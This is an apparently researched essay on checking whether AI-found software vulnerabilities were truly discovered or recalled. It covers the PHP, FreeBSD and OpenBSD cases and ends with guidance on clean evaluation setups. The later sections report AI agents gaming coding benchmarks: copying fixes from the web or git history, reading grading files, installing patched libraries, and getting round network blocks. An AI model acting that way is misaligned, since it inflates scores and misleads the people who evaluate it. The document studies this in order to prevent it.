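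Maintainers rarely publish a duplicate rate. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post by a maintainer of the data-transfer tool curl, says that the project now easily gets very detailed duplicates, and takes the detail as a sign of AI use. It reports that 15–16% of reports turn out to be real vulnerabilities, but the rest include ordinary bugs and mistakes as well as duplicates. PHP's figures don't separate out duplicates either. Between July 1 and October 14, 2026, the team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports, but Daubois counts duplicates together with reports that were invalid or that the team could not reproduce.

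The best-documented single case also comes from PHP. On October 21, 2026, the project released an emergency fix for CVE-2026-109618. If a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data in memory and later treat it as valid. This allowed an attacker to run code on the server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a researcher at Calif reported the root cause on August 11, during an audit that was part of an OpenAI programme. OpenAI independently reported it the same day, and the security company Wiz reported it on August 24.

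PHP's developers had known about the flaw since 2024, when the security company Quarkslab audited the code and a developer fixing one of its findings noticed the first signs of the flaw. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action at the time. The Foundation says the security team developed several possible fixes, each with serious drawbacks, and could not agree on one. In both accounts, the maintainers already knew of the flaw, so it was not a zero-day in August 2026. The August reports added a working attack, which nobody had managed to build in 2024.

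A public search in July 2026 would have found almost no sign of this. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, Mihail Kirov, one of the Quarkslab auditors, describes the public version of the audit report, in which two findings in the same part of PHP had blank pages with a note that details would follow once the fixes were in place. One had a CVE number, but its entry was still unpublished in October 2026. A model could not have learned anything about the bug from the blank pages, but a careful finder who saw them would have had a reason to ask the maintainers before announcing a zero-day.

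Even someone with access to the full report might have missed the connection, because the auditors had described the problem as a crash that could take a server offline. They tested on a common server setup that kills the PHP process after the crash, which hid the more serious damage. Kirov later returned to the 2024 software and test case. To reach the serious version of the flaw, he had to change three characters of the input, add 923 characters of filler and switch to the other common setup. A finder comparing a new bug with an old report should run the old test on more than one setup before deciding the bugs are different.

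### Private reports and attackers' knowledge

Knowledge of a bug can stay private for a long time. Under an older version of the Linux kernel documentation, discussion of reports sent to the security list stays confidential "in perpetuity", even after the fix is public. The finder can only ask the maintainers whether they had an earlier report, when it arrived and whether any of it was ever public.

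Before a coordinated release, maintainers often place a bug under embargo, an agreement to keep it secret until a set date, and share the fix with distributors so they can prepare. This arrangement failed in the PHP case, where, according to Greig, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack and the distributor Chainguard released software containing the fix before the PHP project did. For a time the fix was public only in compiled form, so a search of PHP's source history would not have found it.

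Attackers may have known about the flaw even earlier. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP four days before the patches and about three days before the CVE numbers began to circulate online. Someone may have found the flaw independently, or the details may have leaked from one of the many organisations preparing the fix.

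CVE-2025-6965, the SQLite flaw, is a clearer example of a bug that attackers knew about first. Google's *A summer of security* credits the discovery to Big Sleep, the company's AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, and describes the flaw as "known only to threat actors". A Google spokesperson told The Record that the company's threat intelligence group had found signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day but could not immediately identify the vulnerability. The group passed what it called "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw.

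So the flaw may well have been unknown to SQLite's maintainers, but Big Sleep had at least an indirect hint that an exploitable bug existed, and perhaps one about where to look. Google declined to say what the indicators were, so outsiders cannot judge how much they narrowed the search. The CVE entry lists the finder as Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep", which is a smaller role for the agent than Google's post describes. The model seems unlikely to have recalled a public report, but the case is weak evidence that a model could have found the bug unaided.

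### Could private reports reach a model through its users?

In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, raised another possibility on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. If a maintainer uses an AI service to write a fix for an embargoed bug, the model might later reveal the bug to someone else, because, Stanley wrote, companies running these services feed users' prompts back into training.

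Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that embargoes are too short for this to be the main worry. Bugs reported to those lists can stay under embargo for at most 14 days, far less time than it takes to train a large model. Dahlman thought even the 90 days often given to an upstream project was probably too short.

This is a good answer to the question of leaks during an embargo, but a later model could be trained on the conversation and already know about the bug. Most embargoed bugs are public by then, so the private text adds little to what the model could have read anyway. The exception is a bug that stays secret for years, as the PHP flaw did. PHP's security team now uses OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check incoming reports, so private descriptions of PHP bugs pass through an AI company's systems. There is no sign that OpenAI has trained a model on them.

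Some maintainers regard the risk as a certainty. In *Documentation*, a message on the Linux kernel mailing list, Peisach (2026) quotes senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman as writing that all modern language models feed their output "back into the model for future runs", which makes the data "totally public". Kroah-Hartman gives no source, and his claim goes further than Anthropic's account of how it uses user data. The terms differ by company and account type. A finder can ask the maintainers whether anyone discussed the bug with an AI service before the model's release, and under which terms.

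Torvalds had argued in the same discussion that a bug found with more or less standard AI tools is by definition not secret. Peisach objected that the same logic applies to bugs found without AI, so every bug in public code would count as already known. Torvalds's rule may be sensible for deciding how to handle a report, but it does not help assess a discovery claim. Even if many people could find a bug with the same model, it may be that nobody has written about it, in which case the model cannot have recalled it.

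### How often people find the same bug independently

Lbath and colleagues cite an older rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year. At that rate, the chance that someone else would find a given bug during a 90-day disclosure period is about 1.4%. Coordinated disclosure depends on this chance being small, because keeping a bug secret stops attackers from using it only until they find it themselves.

The reports from 2026 suggest a much higher rate of rediscovery for bugs that AI tools can find. Two organisations reported the PHP flaw on the same day, and a third reported it less than two weeks later. In the oss-security discussion, Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find any bug found with a language model, and to give up on embargoes for such bugs. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three DNS servers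 who seemed to agree. These accounts come from overloaded maintainers, who notice duplicate reports but have no reason to count the bugs reported only once. None of the accounts gives an annual rate to compare with 5.7%.

One experiment, however, found little overlap between the flaws that different models reported. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same versions of three open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models and 100 by only one.

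Part of this low overlap may be due to chance. In Heelan's test, o3 found the ksmbd bug in only 8 of 100 runs, so even two runs of one model can produce quite different lists. The 121 issues were also only potential vulnerabilities, and false reports are less likely to overlap than real bugs.

Two searches may overlap little even when many people report the same bugs. Suppose each search has a 5% chance of finding a certain bug. Two people who each run one search will rarely both find it. But if one person finds it and 50 others search the same code independently, the chance that at least one of them also finds it is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. The rate of rediscovery therefore depends heavily on how many people are looking. It should be high for the Linux kernel and much lower for a small library that only one team has scanned.

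### What a "duplicate" reply proves

If a vendor marks a report as a duplicate, the vendor already knew of the bug, or of one it considers the same, but the model may not have. OpenAI and Calif reported the PHP flaw on the same day, so neither report could have been in the training data of a model that the other used. The developers' knowledge of the flaw from 2024 was private. A vendor could therefore have marked both reports as duplicates even if neither model had read about the bug.

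The finder should still follow up on the reply, because the earlier report may have been public. They should ask for its date, whether anyone outside the project could read it, and what the vendor believed the root cause was. Vendors sometimes group reports by symptom or component, so the one-fix test also applies here. If the earlier report was public before the model's training cutoff and describes the same root cause, the model may have learned the bug from it. If the report was private, or arrived after the release of the model's weights, the finder can no longer claim to have been first but has no new reason to suspect recall.

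## Checking copied code and similar public bugs

A bug can be public even if its own project has no record of it, because programmers copy code between projects and do not always copy the fixes.

In September 2007 MIT fixed a flaw in Kerberos, its software for proving a user's identity over a network. Ubuntu's *CVE-2007-3999* (2007) lists fixes for both Kerberos and a separate library, librpcsecgss, because both contained the faulty function. In 2008 FreeBSD imported a closely related version of that function without the fix. Claude found the flaw there in March 2026, and it was assigned the identifier CVE-2026-4747.

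By then, other projects had copied FreeBSD's version too. MidnightBSD, an operating system descended from FreeBSD, issued an advisory for the same flaw, *MNBSD-2026-12* (2026).

A project can also miss fixes to code that it maintains itself. In April 2026 AISLE, a company that builds AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, scanned the FreeBSD kernel. Fort reports in *System Over Model* that the scan showed the same RPCSEC_GSS code was missing a fix from 2017. The FreeBSD developer responsible for the file server confirmed the bug.

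### Tracing where code came from

The finder needs to look for sibling code, meaning code in another project copied from the same source or written to the same design. The copyright notices at the top of the source file are a good place to start. Open-source licences usually require anyone who copies a file to keep these notices, so they tend to remain even when the code below them changes.

The notices in FreeBSD's *svc_rpcsec_gss.c*, the kernel file containing the CVE-2026-4747 vulnerability, name the FreeBSD developer Doug Rabson with the date 2008, and the University of Michigan and the programmer Dug Song with the date 2000. Below them is a version tag, a line that older version-control systems wrote into each file automatically. It gives the original file name as `svc_auth_gss.c`, revision 1.27, from January 15, 2002.

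FreeBSD's source code also includes a copy of MIT Kerberos, in which *svc_auth_gss.c* is MIT's version of the file. It has the same Michigan notices and a tag for revision 1.28, from October 15, 2002. The two files therefore descend from consecutive revisions of one Michigan file. Michigan, not MIT, was FreeBSD's upstream for this code, so a finder who checked only the direct line from Michigan to FreeBSD could have missed MIT's fix.

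The commits that imported the code match the notices. On August 6, 2008, Rabson added RPCSEC_GSS to FreeBSD's libraries, and FreeBSD's history describes the code as based on "an old implementation from the University of Michigan". Rabson (2008) announced the kernel version in *svn commit* on November 3.

Function and file names are less reliable. The faulty function is `svcauth_gss_validate()` in MIT's file and `svc_rpc_gss_validate()` in FreeBSD's, so a search for one name misses the other. File names can also produce false matches. The operating system illumos has a file with the same name as FreeBSD's, but credits it to Sun and to OpenVision, whose notice dates from 1993. ReactOS's *auth_gss.c* carries the Michigan notices, but it contains the client's half of the protocol, and the flaw is in the server's half.

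Variable names and comments sometimes survive copying better than function names. Both faulty functions have a buffer named `rpchdr` and a comment about reconstructing the RPC header for signing. A search for either would have connected the two functions.

### How clone detection works

Clone-detection tools look for copied functions without relying on names. A typical tool works like this:

1. It splits each function into tokens, which are the individual names, numbers and symbols, and discards comments and spacing.
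2. It replaces the names with placeholders, so that `total = price * count` and `sum = cost * n` both become `NAME = NAME * NAME`.
3. It cuts the tokens into short overlapping runs, for example of five tokens each, and computes a hash of every run.
4. It compares the hashes from different functions and reports pairs that share a large enough proportion.

A small edit changes only the runs that include it. Suppose two functions have 100 different runs each and share 80 of them. Together they have 120 different runs, so their similarity is 80/120, or 67%. A tool that hashed each whole function would find no match.

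If the threshold is too low, the tool reports many unrelated functions that share common patterns, and if it is too high, the tool misses heavily edited copies. Some tools compare the structure of the code instead of runs of tokens, which handles rearranged lines better but takes longer. None of these methods will reliably find a mistake that two programmers made independently while implementing the same design. To find that kind of match, the finder has to search advisories using the description of the root cause that leaves out names.

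A match also does not show whether the sibling has the flaw. A fix of a few lines barely changes the similarity score, so MIT's function would match FreeBSD's closely both before and after the 2007 fix. The finder therefore has to compare the functions line by line. If the sibling has a check that the vulnerable function lacks, that check may be an earlier fix, and the sibling's history should show who added it, when and why.

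### CVE-2007-3999 and CVE-2026-4747 compared

MIT's function had the same flaw as FreeBSD's, with the same buffer and credential sizes. Both functions rebuild the header of an incoming request so that the server can check its signature. The header's eight 4-byte fields take up 32 bytes of a 128-byte buffer, which leaves 96 bytes for a credential that can be up to 400 bytes long. The overflow is therefore at most 304 bytes.

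FreeBSD's function before the fix is nearly identical to MIT's unpatched function. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, a blog post about repeating AISLE's experiments, shows the FreeBSD version, which has 14 statements from the line that clears the buffer to the end of the copying step. MIT's function has 13 of them in the same order, and the remaining one differs only in a type conversion.

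MIT needed two attempts to fix its version. Yu (2007), in *MITKRB5-SA-2007-006*, published a patch on September 4 that copied the credential only if it was no longer than the whole 128-byte buffer. That check ignored the 32 bytes already in use, so a 128-byte credential could still overflow the buffer by 32 bytes. The next day, MIT (2007) published a corrected patch that rounds the credential's length up to a multiple of four, adds 32, and rejects the request if the total is more than 128.

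| Version of the function | Longest credential copied | Space left | Largest overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, before the fix | 400 bytes | 96 bytes | 304 bytes |
| MIT, first patch | 128 bytes | 96 bytes | 32 bytes |
| MIT, corrected patch | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | None |
| FreeBSD, before the fix | 400 bytes | 96 bytes | 304 bytes |
| FreeBSD, after the fix | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | None |

FreeBSD eventually made the same kind of fix, adding a check that the credential fits before the function copies it (markj, 2026, *rpcsec_gss*). FreeBSD's history also includes a commit with the same title for the second copy of the code, in the library outside the kernel.

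The public records agree on the main dates and versions, apart from small differences:

| | CVE-2007-3999 | CVE-2026-4747 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | Kerberos 1.4 to 1.6.2 | FreeBSD 8.0 until the March 2026 fix |
| Disclosure | September 4, 2007 | March 26, 2026 |
| Working fix | September 5, 2007 | March 26, 2026 |
| Finder | Tenable Network Security | Nicholas Carlini, using Claude |
| Michigan revision | 1.28 | 1.27 |

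For the Kerberos flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2007-3999* (2007), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the same versions as MIT but a publication date of September 5. A repost of an analysis by Rival Security lists the last affected version as 1.16.2, but MIT's advisory lists it as 1.6.2.

The FreeBSD flaw affected all supported versions, according to FreeBSD's advisory (2026). MITRE's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026) shows that FreeBSD reserved the CVE number on March 24 and published the entry on March 26. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN* dates the patch to March 25, probably because the ledger uses Pacific time and the advisory uses UTC.

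FreeBSD's kernel import came 14 months after MIT's corrected patch, but Rabson started from a Michigan revision more than five years older than the patch. MIT thanks Kevin Coffman of the University of Michigan for helping to correct the patch, so at least one person there knew about the flaw before the import. MIT's September advisory warned about other programs that used its library, but not about other projects with their own copies of the code. Three months earlier, in an advisory about a different flaw, MIT (2007) had warned that other libraries derived from SunRPC, an older RPC library, might be vulnerable. A similar warning in September might have prompted someone to look for other copies of the Michigan file.

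Carlini's report to FreeBSD does not mention the 2007 flaw. He was uneasy about how obvious the bug looked, and wrote that it "feels like something that would have been caught". Someone had found it in MIT's copy of the code more than 18 years earlier. A bug that looks too simple to have survived for so long is a good reason to check for sibling code.

### Did Claude retrieve the finding?

flyingpenguin's claim that the finding came from MIT's 2007 patch describes transfer rather than recall. MIT's patch changed only MIT's file, so the one-fix test counts two bugs, and there is no known public description of the FreeBSD bug from before Carlini's report. But the two bugs are about as closely related as separate bugs can be, since MIT's added lines would also have fixed FreeBSD's function.

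Claude, very probably the Mythos Preview model, had likely been trained on text about the 2007 flaw. MIT's advisory explains the flaw in plain English and includes the patch. CVE databases and Linux distributions repeated the description, and later versions of MIT Kerberos contain the repaired function. Anthropic does not publish a list of its training documents, so outsiders cannot confirm that Claude was trained on any of this.

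Even if a similar public bug was in Claude's training data, Claude may not have used it. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave more than 25 models a short program from the OWASP Benchmark, which Fort considers almost certain to be in large models' training data. The program looks vulnerable but is safe, and many of the models got it wrong.

Claude might also have read the fix during the run. FreeBSD switched to MIT's version of an authentication library in August 2025, and newer versions of FreeBSD's source code include MIT's repaired file. If Claude searched one of those versions, the repaired function may have been on the same machine in a different directory. Anyone with the transcript could check whether Claude opened that file.

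The main argument against retrieval is that Claude did not need it to find the bug. Copying data into a fixed-size buffer without checking the length is one of the best-known mistakes in C. In FreeBSD's function, the size of the buffer and the unchecked copy are fewer than 20 lines apart. The surrounding code shows that the length comes from the network, which a reader also needs to know.

There is no direct evidence of retrieval either. Nothing Anthropic has published shows Claude mentioning Kerberos, MIT or CVE-2007-3999 while it searched, but this is weak evidence against retrieval because the company has not released the transcript. The fix suggested in the report, a larger buffer, also differs from the length check that MIT had added. But Carlini says he wrote the report himself, so the suggestion may not have been Claude's.

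A capable model would probably find this bug whether or not it had read about the 2007 MIT flaw, so the finding is almost no evidence of whether Claude recalled that flaw or found the bug independently. flyingpenguin is right that a nearly identical flaw was already public. But showing that Claude recalled it would require direct evidence, such as a transcript that refers to the MIT flaw, or a test in which the model misses the bug after someone renames the functions and variables.

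### What the tests on small models show

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, AISLE tested whether much smaller models could also recognise the FreeBSD flaw. Fort, AISLE's founder, reports that all eight did. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, for each token of text. Fort argues that this shows the system around a model matters more than the model itself. AISLE builds such systems, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

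The models had a much easier task than Claude. Fort gave each one the faulty function on its own and told it that the function handled credentials from the network and that the length came from the packet. Each model answered a single request, without tools.

Most of the models correctly calculated that 96 bytes remained in the buffer. DeepSeek R1 gave 88 because it counted two header fields twice. Fort considers 88 arguably the most precise answer, but the eight fields that the function writes already include those two. Kimi K2 gave 96 but put the overflow at 312 bytes instead of 304. These look like mistakes in working through the code, although a model could make the same mistakes after recognising the flaw from memory.

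A reader then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when given the repaired function. Fort ran more tests and found that this was common:

| Model | Found the flaw in the old function | Recognised the repaired function as safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
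| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A vulnerability report from the models in the bottom three rows is weak evidence that the function is vulnerable. They named the real overflow in the old code, but they also invented a problem in the new code. For the new code, they usually argued that an attacker could supply a negative length, which is impossible because FreeBSD stores the length as an unsigned number.

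AISLE's follow-up test was harder because it gave six models the whole 1,653-line file. The test program first had a model write a security briefing on the file and later had models review each reported bug. Fort's results add up to 13 detections in 18 runs on the vulnerable file and 17 correct results in 18 runs on the repaired one. The prompts were designed for this type of bug but did not identify the faulty function.

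clearbluejar then ran the same program with two open models on about 50 files of FreeBSD's RPC code. At first both models missed the flaw. Gemma 4 31B imagined a length check that was not in the code, and GPT-OSS-20b found the overflow but discarded it after two of its three reviews were uncertain. When clearbluejar repeated the failed steps, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further runs and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14.

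False alarms were a bigger problem. Gemma's first search produced 30 supposedly valid findings, but only one was a real bug, and it was not CVE-2026-4747. Adding a check for whether an attacker could reach each bug cut the list to five. The right finding is easy to pick out of such a list if you already know the answer, but someone searching for an unknown bug has to check every entry.

All these tests took place after FreeBSD had published the flaw, which limits what they can show about discovery. Fort and clearbluejar knew which file to include and could recognise the right answer. Claude had no such help when it searched FreeBSD and had to choose among hundreds of files.

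Prior exposure is also a problem for the tests. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-20b in August 2025, so its training data could not include FreeBSD's 2026 advisory. But it could have included MIT's 2007 advisory, as could Claude's. Small models generally memorise less of the rare text in their training data than large ones do, so their success makes it less likely that finding the flaw depends on remembering the MIT advisory. GPT-OSS-20b and Claude could still have applied something they learned from it. So although the tests are good evidence that the flaw is easy to recognise, they are only weak evidence about how Claude found it.

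### A harder bug in OpenBSD

Claude Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD that is much harder to spot. It affects selective acknowledgement (SACK), an extension to TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. When part of the data is missing, SACK lets the receiver tell the sender which later parts have arrived, so the sender can resend only the missing part.

OpenBSD keeps a list of holes, which are ranges of data that it has sent but the other computer has not acknowledged. When a new acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD deletes the holes that it fills and may add a new hole at the end of the list. As Carlini and colleagues explain, the bug depends on two faults and an integer overflow:

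- **Missing check:** OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible, but not the start. This was usually harmless.
- **Unsafe list update:** If one acknowledgement deleted the only hole and also added a new one, the kernel tried to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed, and crashed. For this to happen, the start of the range had to be at or before the start of the hole, but also after the highest byte already acknowledged. No ordinary number can be both.
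- **Integer overflow:** TCP numbers its data with 32-bit integers that wrap around to zero. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by subtracting them and checking whether the result was negative. This gives the wrong answer when the numbers are too far apart.

The overflow is easier to see with 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255. When the computer treats the result of a subtraction as a signed number, anything from 128 to 255 counts as negative. Suppose the hole starts at 10, the highest acknowledged byte is 20, and the new range starts at 143. 143 − 10 = 133, which counts as negative, so the computer treats 143 as coming before 10. 143 − 20 = 123, which counts as positive, so it also treats 143 as coming after 20. Both conditions are now true, so the unsafe update can happen.

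A reader can find the FreeBSD flaw by comparing two lengths. To find the OpenBSD flaw, the reader has to notice a missing check that looks harmless, see that the list update is unsafe in a case that appears impossible, and then realise that the missing check makes that case possible. It was the most serious bug Carlini and colleagues found in about a thousand runs of their system on OpenBSD, which cost less than $20,000 in total.

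AISLE's results also suggest that the OpenBSD bug is much harder for models to recognise than the FreeBSD flaw. Fort gave the OpenBSD code to the eight models that had all recognised the FreeBSD flaw. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole bug in one attempt. Kimi K2 explained part of it, DeepSeek R1 dismissed the possibility of wraparound, and Qwen3 32B called the code "robust". Fort's prompts often included hints, such as a suggestion to consider wraparound, and the models would probably have done worse without them.

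Other TCP implementations have had related problems, but bugs with similar descriptions can have different root causes. In June 2019 Netflix disclosed CVE-2019-11477, known as SACK Panic, in which an integer overflow in Linux's SACK code let a remote attacker crash the machine. The OpenBSD bug also fits that description, but the number that overflowed in Linux was a 16-bit count of packet segments, and the fix would not help anyone find the faults in OpenBSD's list of holes.

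A closer match is in a part of the Linux code that was not vulnerable, where a long comment explains how the start of a SACK range can wrap around and appear to be in the wrong place. The code rejects such ranges. The comment has been public since the late 2000s and is probably in the training data of most large models. It could have helped a model that had learned from it identify OpenBSD's missing check on the start of the range as a possible problem. The model would still have had to find the unsafe list update, which the comment does not describe.

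The other BSD systems would be the next place to look, because they have often shared network code with OpenBSD. Few models seem able to find the OpenBSD bug without help, so an earlier description of the whole bug would be stronger evidence of transfer than the MIT advisory is in the FreeBSD case.

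## What the model could look up during the run

A model that never saw a bug in training can still find the answer through the files and tools it can use during the run. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, points out that such leaks can happen even when the test is newer than the model.

### Where an answer might be

| Place | What the model might find |
|---|---|
| The web | An advisory, the repaired source file or a blog post about the bug |
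| Later commits and other branches | A fix that is missing from the version under test |
| Older commits | A fix for a similar bug |
| Changelog | A line such as "fixed a crash on long file names" |
| Issue numbers in comments | A search term that leads to a fix |
| Tests | A test named `test_long_name_overflow`, or a file that triggers the bug |
| Installed packages and caches | A repaired copy of the same program |
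| The prompt | The type of bug, the faulty file or the number of a related issue |

The finder in the sample record deleted Fernleaf's commit history but left its changelog, so the model could still have read a hint there.

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that give a model an old version of a program and a description of a bug to fix. The developers fixed the bug long ago, so the answer is public. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at one such benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of the attempts, Claude found the fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's Git history. With both routes closed, Claude's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Jain works on Cursor's coding tools, and Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

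Claude's score fell by much less than the share of attempts that used a known fix, so Claude could probably have solved many of those tasks without the fix. A log of a model opening a fix therefore doesn't prove that the model needed it, but the finder can no longer use that run as evidence of independent discovery.

Models have also looked up answers during security tests. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a puzzle by finding a published solution, and one in which o3 did.

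Some leaks are harder to foresee. In one of Jain's examples, the test machine had a newer version of the program jq installed. When the model failed to trigger the bug there, it concluded that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that copied the code it was supposed to write from a leftover build folder. CAISI found that o3 had installed the newest version of a library to read the fixed code, and that models had found a Cybench answer in a configuration file.

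*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that models could find the fixing commit using only the number of a proposed change, given in the task description. Removing later commits lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8 points. The search takes one command, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives `git log --grep="8486"` as an example.

### The same tasks with and without later commits

*Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of the Git route. Each SWE-Bench-Pro task comes in a container, a packaged system with the project and its tools installed. The project files date from before the fix, but the Git database also holds later commits, which a model can read with ordinary commands.

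Gupta and colleagues made a second set of containers with the same files but without the later commits and development branches. The models had no internet access in either set. A model that did not use later commits should therefore have scored about the same in both.

| Model | Solved with later commits present | Solved with later commits removed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | 14.36 |
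| Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 51.40% | 49.68% | 1.72 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 46.70% | 45.22% | 1.48 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.57% | 57.45% | 1.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.47% | 55.90% | 0.57 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 46.37% | 45.82% | 0.55 |
| Grok 4.2 | 51.57% | 51.02% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 53.87% | 53.51% | 0.36 |
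| Sonnet 4.0 | 44.26% | 44.10% | 0.16 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50.15% | 50.10% | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.44% | 47.68% | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.43% | 50.04% | −0.61 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so a drop of less than about two points may be due to chance. Only the first four models' scores fell by clearly more than that.

The researchers also searched the logs for runs in which a model displayed the exact fixing commit and then solved the task. They found such runs for 4.67% of the tasks with Opus 4.6. This is a lower bound, because a model can see the same change in other ways, such as by comparing two branches. For GPT-5.4 the figure was 5.33%, which is larger than the drop in its score, so it may have been able to solve some of those tasks without seeing the fix.

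The effect grew when Gupta and colleagues told four Qwen models to read a file's past changes before editing it and to search all branches for names in the task description. Qwen3.6 27B then solved 66.81% of the tasks. Under the normal prompt, it solved 51.40%, or 49.68% with later commits removed. Qwen3-Coder Next rose to 64.51%, about 21 points above its score without later commits. The researchers do not report results for the new prompt with later commits removed, so some of the gain may have come from older commits.

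In Jain's tests, by contrast, Opus 4.6's SWE-bench Pro score fell by less than one point, even though Jain had blocked access to the web as well as the history. The prompts may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude models did better when told to make many tool calls, such as 50 or more, and a model that runs more commands has more chances to come across the fix. Jain also saw more attempts to look up answers when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

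Training can make a model more likely to look up the fix. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a model trained to fix bugs in projects that still contained later commits. The model looked at those commits in about 5% of attempts early in training and in 99% by step 200, because finding the fix earned it more reward.

All these tasks involved fixing a bug that the prompt described and that already had a known fix. A model searching for new vulnerabilities has no description to work from, and often no fix exists. The figures therefore show that models use this route, but not how often it matters in vulnerability discovery. It could have mattered in the invented Tarnbox example, because a full copy of the project's repository would have included the March 9 fix on the development branch, which Example-5 could have read even while running offline.

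### An answer in the older history

Removing later commits does not remove every answer. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a flaw in bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from HTML. The flaw was in how the library compared tag names, and the task description identified it as a regression of issue #56, meaning that an old problem had come back.

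Before editing any code, Claude ran one `git log` search for that issue number and found the commit that had fixed the original problem. Claude followed the old fix almost line for line, and its final message referred to "the fix pattern used before". Its patch stopped the attack and passed the test the project's developers had written for their own fix.

Le and colleagues call this a perfectly reasonable strategy, because a human developer would do the same. But the result is weak evidence about whether Claude could have worked out the fix from the code. Gupta and colleagues' cleaning method would not have prevented this, because the method keeps everything up to the version under test. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) reports the same gap. Its researchers removed later commits, then checked 386 logs and found five runs in which the model had opened an older commit that changed a file it needed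 to fix.

Published scores on security benchmarks may have this problem too. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets used to test vulnerability repair, and six supply the project's full history.

### How to set up a clean run

To rule out these routes, the finder can repeat the search in a workspace that contains only the code under test:

1. Install everything the program needs, then delete any other copies of the program, including installed packages, old build folders and download caches.
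2. Copy the files of the version under test to an empty folder, leaving out the `.git` folder, and create a new repository with one commit.
3. Remove the changelog and any tests for past bugs. Delete issue and CVE numbers from comments.
4. Use neutral names for folders and added files, such as `project` instead of `name-overflow`. Keep the type of bug, the suspected file and related issues out of the prompt.
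5. Run the model's tools as an ordinary user in a container with no network connection. If the model's developer offers a built-in web search, turn it off, because it runs on the developer's servers and not in the container.
6. From inside the container, check that `git log --all` shows one commit, that `git remote` shows nothing, and that an attempt to connect to the internet fails.
7. Log every command the model runs, with its full output.
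8. After the run, search the log for CVE numbers, issue numbers, web addresses, commit hashes and distinctive lines from any known fix. Read the log around each match.

A new repository is safer than a cleaned one. After someone deletes a Git branch, its commits stay on disk for a while, and anyone with a commit's hash can still display it. Cleaning can also fail without warning. *Arctic-SWE* reports that one training run had gone 240 steps before a check for remaining branches revealed that the cleaning step was missing.

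The block on the model's internet access has to be outside the model's control. With its search tool turned off, the model can still download pages from the command line with `curl`, and it can change proxy settings meant to stop this.

Some tests leave part of the network open. *VulnBump* (2026) blocks GitHub and several mirrors but lets models download packages, because it tests whether they can replace vulnerable packages with safe ones. In a discovery run, the same access could let the model download a patched version of the program. Installing the program's dependencies in advance avoids this.

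File permissions matter if the answer is stored on the machine the model uses. Le and colleagues reproduced an old mistake of theirs by giving the model full administrator rights, which let it read the files used for grading. Claude found the official patch for a PHP bug in those files, and its own edits matched the patch exactly.

The model's transcript may not be a complete log of the run. Le and colleagues noticed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was sending requests to a second model that did not appear in its output. They found these requests in the records of the server that passed requests to Anthropic. The requests were only safety checks on commands, but a finder should keep the server records as well as the transcript.

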